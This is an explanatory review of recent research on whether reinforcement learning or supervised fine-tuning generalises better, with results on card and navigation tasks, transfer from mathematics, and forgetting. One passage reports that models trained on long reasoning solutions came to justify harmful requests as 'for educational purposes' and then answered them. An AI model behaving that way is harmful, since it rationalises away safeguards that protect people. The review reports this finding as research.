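As total computing power grows, developers may have good reason to use a larger share of it for reinforcement learning, even when that stage comes after pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the computing power for both stages together. Pretraining contributed most to performance when the total was small, but the best share for reinforcement learning increased as the total grew. Reinforcement learning contributed more directly to pass@1 (success on a single attempt), while pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) depended more on pretraining. Models with better pretraining also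 gained more from reinforcement learning.

It is still fair to call the later stage an "add-on" in that it depends on what pretraining supplies, but the term makes the stage sound optional. A base model that can find a correct answer in 256 attempts isn't much use to someone who needs the first answer to be correct and can't check all 256.

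## Experiments on which kind of training generalises better

A model that reliably solves familiar problems may still fail when a problem changes slightly. Both sides of the dispute claim to explain generalisation, one as a pattern that keeps matching over a wider range and the other as the use of past experience to earn reward in a new situation. Since 2025, researchers have tested generalisation mostly by training copies of one pretrained model in different ways and then changing the task. Most of these experiments compare training on rewards with training on example answers. They concern how best to change a model that has already learned a great deal by prediction, except for one experiment on vision that starts from scratch.

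### A jack that counts as 11

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the debate's slogan (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and pictures, on a card game in which it has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the rule each time.

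Suppose the model has to make 24 from a jack, 7, 5 and 4. Under the familiar rule, the jack counts as 10, so (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works. If the jack counts as 11 instead, the same method gives 26, and the model has to find another, such as (11 − 7) × 5 + 4.

In a second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass points and then has to answer with "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, training it on black suits and testing it on red ones, or training it on routes in New York and testing it in other cities. The models in each comparison started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Each then got equal computing power for more training of one kind or the other.

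| Changed version | Shared start | More reinforcement learning | More supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

On the familiar rules, Chu and colleagues identify only the card pictures as a task where supervised training fell behind, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix it. So the slogan accurately describes their results on changed tasks, although the gains on the card rules are small. The 1.3% figure for direction words is far worse than guessing, probably because the model could still find its way but kept answering "northwest" when it should have said "left".

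Reinforcement learning needed help to generalise well. A program checked each answer and replied, and the model could then try again. Training raised the score on the changed card rule by about 6 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. Reinforcement learning also failed in every run that skipped supervised training, because the model produced rambling responses in which the program couldn't find an answer to reward. When supervised training had gone on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't restore the score on the changed rule.

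*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces most of the memorising to training prompts that never change. It reports that supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning once the prompts varied and the examples included worked reasoning. This makes sense, because if every training prompt says that a jack is 10, a model can ignore that sentence without making any mistakes in training. The rules "a jack is 10" and "a jack is whatever the prompt says" fit the examples equally well, and by the no-free-lunch theorems only a bias can favour one of them.

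But the reward didn't distinguish between these two rules either. Reinforcement learning may have done better because the model could already read instructions and the training left that ability mostly intact.

### When to stop

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card and navigation tasks, but tested the model throughout supervised training. The score on the changed card rule peaked early and then fell, while the score on the familiar rule kept rising. They also started reinforcement learning from many points during supervised training. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss when it started from the middle, but it rarely beat the early peak. Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote this paper.

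On this evidence, reinforcement learning restores lost generalisation more than it creates new generalisation. The comparison slightly favours supervised training, though, because the researchers found its peak by testing on the changed rule. A developer who doesn't know how a task will change can't do that, and Jin and colleagues found that errors on familiar problems don't show when the peak has passed.

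They think reward helps partly because many problems have several solutions. For example, four sixes can make 24 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 or as 6 × 6 − 6 − 6. Supervised training on the first solution makes the second less likely, even though it is also correct, whereas training with a reward counts both as correct.

Long supervised training isn't always harmful. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning generalised well only after enough supervised training, and continuing the supervised training until the model had nearly memorised its examples did no harm.

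### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the value of a jack tests only a narrow kind of generalisation. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. The researchers first compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. Because these models also differed in many other ways, the researchers then ran a controlled test on Qwen3-14B-Base.

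Both copies of the model trained on the same mathematics questions. One learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, which the researchers had filtered for correct answers. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. The average scores were:

| Type of test | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
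| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Supervised training transferred to other reasoning tasks on average, though the model got worse at programming. It failed mainly on tasks such as conversation and following instructions. On one test of whether a model can spot made-up claims, the model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that low may reflect answers in the wrong form more than lost knowledge, but the model would still be worse for users.

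Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found weak transfer when they trained the same base model for one pass through about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. When they extended the training to eight passes, scores in other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and overtook the base model's. By the end, the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples also worked better than one pass through 20,000, although one might expect repetition to encourage memorising.

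The quality of the examples made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the programming score fell to 20.4%, well below the base model's. Long solutions to Countdown puzzles raised the score to 43.8%, even though they contained no programming. The model had apparently learned general habits, such as checking its work and backtracking. But a smaller version of the model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or nothing from the mathematics solutions that helped the larger one.

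Some of the transfer was unwanted. After training on long solutions, models also became more likely to generate a justification for answering a harmful request, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes", and then answer it.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest stopping supervised training early, while Ren and colleagues' suggest continuing. Model size may explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights on long mathematics solutions. The larger model's average score on other tests fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models recovered less from the early dip, so the Qwen models may never have reached the stage at which longer training helps.

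Ren and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, with the same base model, questions and number of updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, but the two methods used different total amounts of computing power.

### Equal numbers of answers

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model many more answers to learn from than supervised training does. A model that tries each question eight times learns from eight answers, while a supervised model typically gets one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured generalisation with twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning.

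With one correct answer per question, supervised training roughly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other tests. It nearly caught up when the researchers used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reinforcement learning model had produced during its training. When they added 98,000 wrong answers, to match that model's total number of attempts, the two methods performed equally well. Wrong answers may help because they often contain correct steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which the model then used in other subjects.

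With the best dataset, supervised training outperformed reinforcement learning. However, 90% of the answers in that dataset came from the model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire these abilities without being rewarded itself, but rewards had shaped most of the answers it copied. DeepSeek-R1, one of the teacher models that Ren and colleagues tried, had also learned to reason with rewards.

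*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) avoided this problem by taking the examples from the base model. Qwen3-4B-Base tried each of 100 counting problems 192 times. A program picked out the correct answers, and the model then trained on them. Reinforcement learning used the same problems, the same program and the same total of 19,200 attempts. On new problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 8.4 points higher than the one trained on correct answers when the training set was easy, and 9.2 points higher when it was mixed.

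On a third set, which contained only problems the base model sometimes solved, reinforcement learning scored 77.8% and supervised training 66.9%. Chaudhry had registered this comparison in advance and tuned only the supervised method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Reinforcement learning had more attempts on this set, but its lead was similar on the sets where attempts were equal.

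The supervised models barely improved on the base model's 67.3%. One likely reason is that they mostly practised what they could already do, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers from the mixed set were to hard problems. Chaudhry recovered about 30% of the gap on the third set by collecting fresh answers over three rounds as the model improved. The rest of the gap may come from learning from mistakes, or from updating the source of the answers at every step instead of three times.

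This is a useful reply to Hou and colleagues, but the new cases were only more problems of the same kind. Chaudhry also tested longer problems, but so many answers hit the length limit that the result is inconclusive. The base model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so, as in the pass@k dispute, training with reward mainly made the model more reliable.

Other attempts to explain the gap by the choice of data have had mixed results. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning in vision-language models to its focus on problems of medium difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same reward. Supervised training beat reinforcement learning on changed cases once hard examples were removed from its data. But in Chaudhry's experiment, selecting suitable problems didn't help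 supervised training.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, drawing on the same pool of training problems. Reinforcement learning did better on every new task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. The supervised training relied on artificial explanations, whose quality may have limited its results.

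### Staying close to the start

Reinforcement learning might generalise better partly because it does less damage to the skills a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning and supervised training, tried dozens of settings, and compared models that had reached the same score on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly weakened old skills, but supervised training often weakened them while improving the new one.

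Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it can only strengthen answers the model already gives, which moves the model toward a nearby solution. Supervised training moves the model toward the supplied answers, however unlikely the model was to produce them.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. A model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, training with reward removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the model is instead trained on supervised examples that all say B, it learns to always give B. Both methods make the model always answer correctly, but supervised training changes it more.

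Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change:

KL = Σ p_new × log₂(p_new / p_old)

Training with rewards doubled the probability of each correct answer, so the new model's divergence from the old one is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Supervised training raised the probability of B from 0.1 to 1, which gives a divergence of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was the same measure with the old and new models swapped.

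To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that recognised digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

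The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the small network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed examples, including wrong ones to avoid, forgot about as much as ordinary supervised training. These results are good evidence that training with reward protects old skills because it usually involves learning from one's own attempts, not because of the reward itself.

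A model could retain all its old skills and still fail to generalise to a new kind of problem. But retention and generalisation overlap in Chu and colleagues' tests, because a model that could already follow a rule in its prompt only had to keep doing so. This explanation also depends on pretraining. An untrained network has no useful skills to preserve, so staying close to where it started wouldn't help.

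Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed their model's word probabilities less than supervised training did. Their measure of changes inside the network supports the explanation less. On non-reasoning tasks, the measure was similar after reinforcement learning (36.9) and supervised training (38.2), even though the average scores on those tasks were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively.

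Later work has supported parts of *RL's Razor* and complicated others. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting under reinforcement learning, but forgot badly when supervised training replaced it. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that had moved almost exactly the same distance from their starting point, by a different measure from the one in *RL's Razor*, but one kept 83% of its old performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that forgetting doesn't depend only on how much a model changes.

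*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old model on the new task protects old skills only if the new task's data is similar to the old data. Training a model on its own samples doesn't guarantee a small change either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies a method in which a model writes its own answers but then learns to match a version of itself that has extra information, and proves that this target can move the model further from where it started than a simple reward would.

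The size of each training step may matter more than any of this. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), models learned to match a teacher's probabilities, and smaller steps prevented most of the forgetting without reducing the score on the new task. Training on the models' own samples made much less difference. This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because these models learned from a teacher and not from rewards, but it shows that developers can reduce forgetting in simpler ways.

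Another approach is to change the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes multiplying each word's prediction gradient by the word's probability, which cancels the extra weight that ordinary supervised training gives to unlikely words. It reports better generalisation without having the model sample answers or receive rewards. *PriFT* (2026) also found that the method produced a better model than ordinary supervised training, but the model then gained less from reinforcement learning, apparently because its answers had become less varied.

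### Pictures with and without captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong, LeCun and colleagues compared learning from images alone with learning from images and language. They trained networks with between 1 and 7 billion weights from scratch on the same 2 billion images from the web. One kind, CLIP, also received the text that came with each image and learned to match the two. The other, Web-DINO, received only the images and learned to produce similar numerical descriptions of different views of the same picture.

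This experiment tested how well the networks generalised to new tasks. The researchers froze each network, connected it to the same language model, and trained that model to answer questions about pictures. They then ran 16 tests covering general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and visual details such as the positions of objects.

At 2 billion weights, CLIP averaged 53.0% and Web-DINO, which was trained only on images, averaged 50.8%. But CLIP largely stopped improving after 3 billion, while Web-DINO kept improving and overtook it at 5 billion. Web-DINO also did well on older vision tests, such as outlining objects and judging depth. This supports the view that a large enough learner can find most of the useful structure in images without descriptions.

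Language helped most with reading text and charts, where, at 2 billion weights, CLIP scored 36.1% and Web-DINO 26.8%. Web-DINO, which was trained only on images, didn't close this gap until it had 7 billion weights and had processed 8 billion images, counting repeats. CLIP can also sort pictures into categories named in words without further training, which an image-only network can't do. The best caption-trained model in the wider comparison, SigLIP 2, averaged 62.0%, ahead of Web-DINO's best score of 59.9%, though SigLIP 2 had processed more than five times as many images.

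Choosing different images had a larger effect than adding captions. When Fan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-weight network only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score for text and charts rose to 40.4%, above CLIP's. They used a model that understands language to pick out those images, so language influenced what the network learned even though it never saw a caption.

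The question-answering tests also depend on the attached language model, which had already been trained on text and example answers. They measure how useful the visual knowledge is to such a model, and can't show that a system trained only on images could answer questions. However, Fan and colleagues also compared the networks with language models before connecting them. As the image-only networks grew and were trained on more pictures, they grouped images more like language models grouped the corresponding captions.
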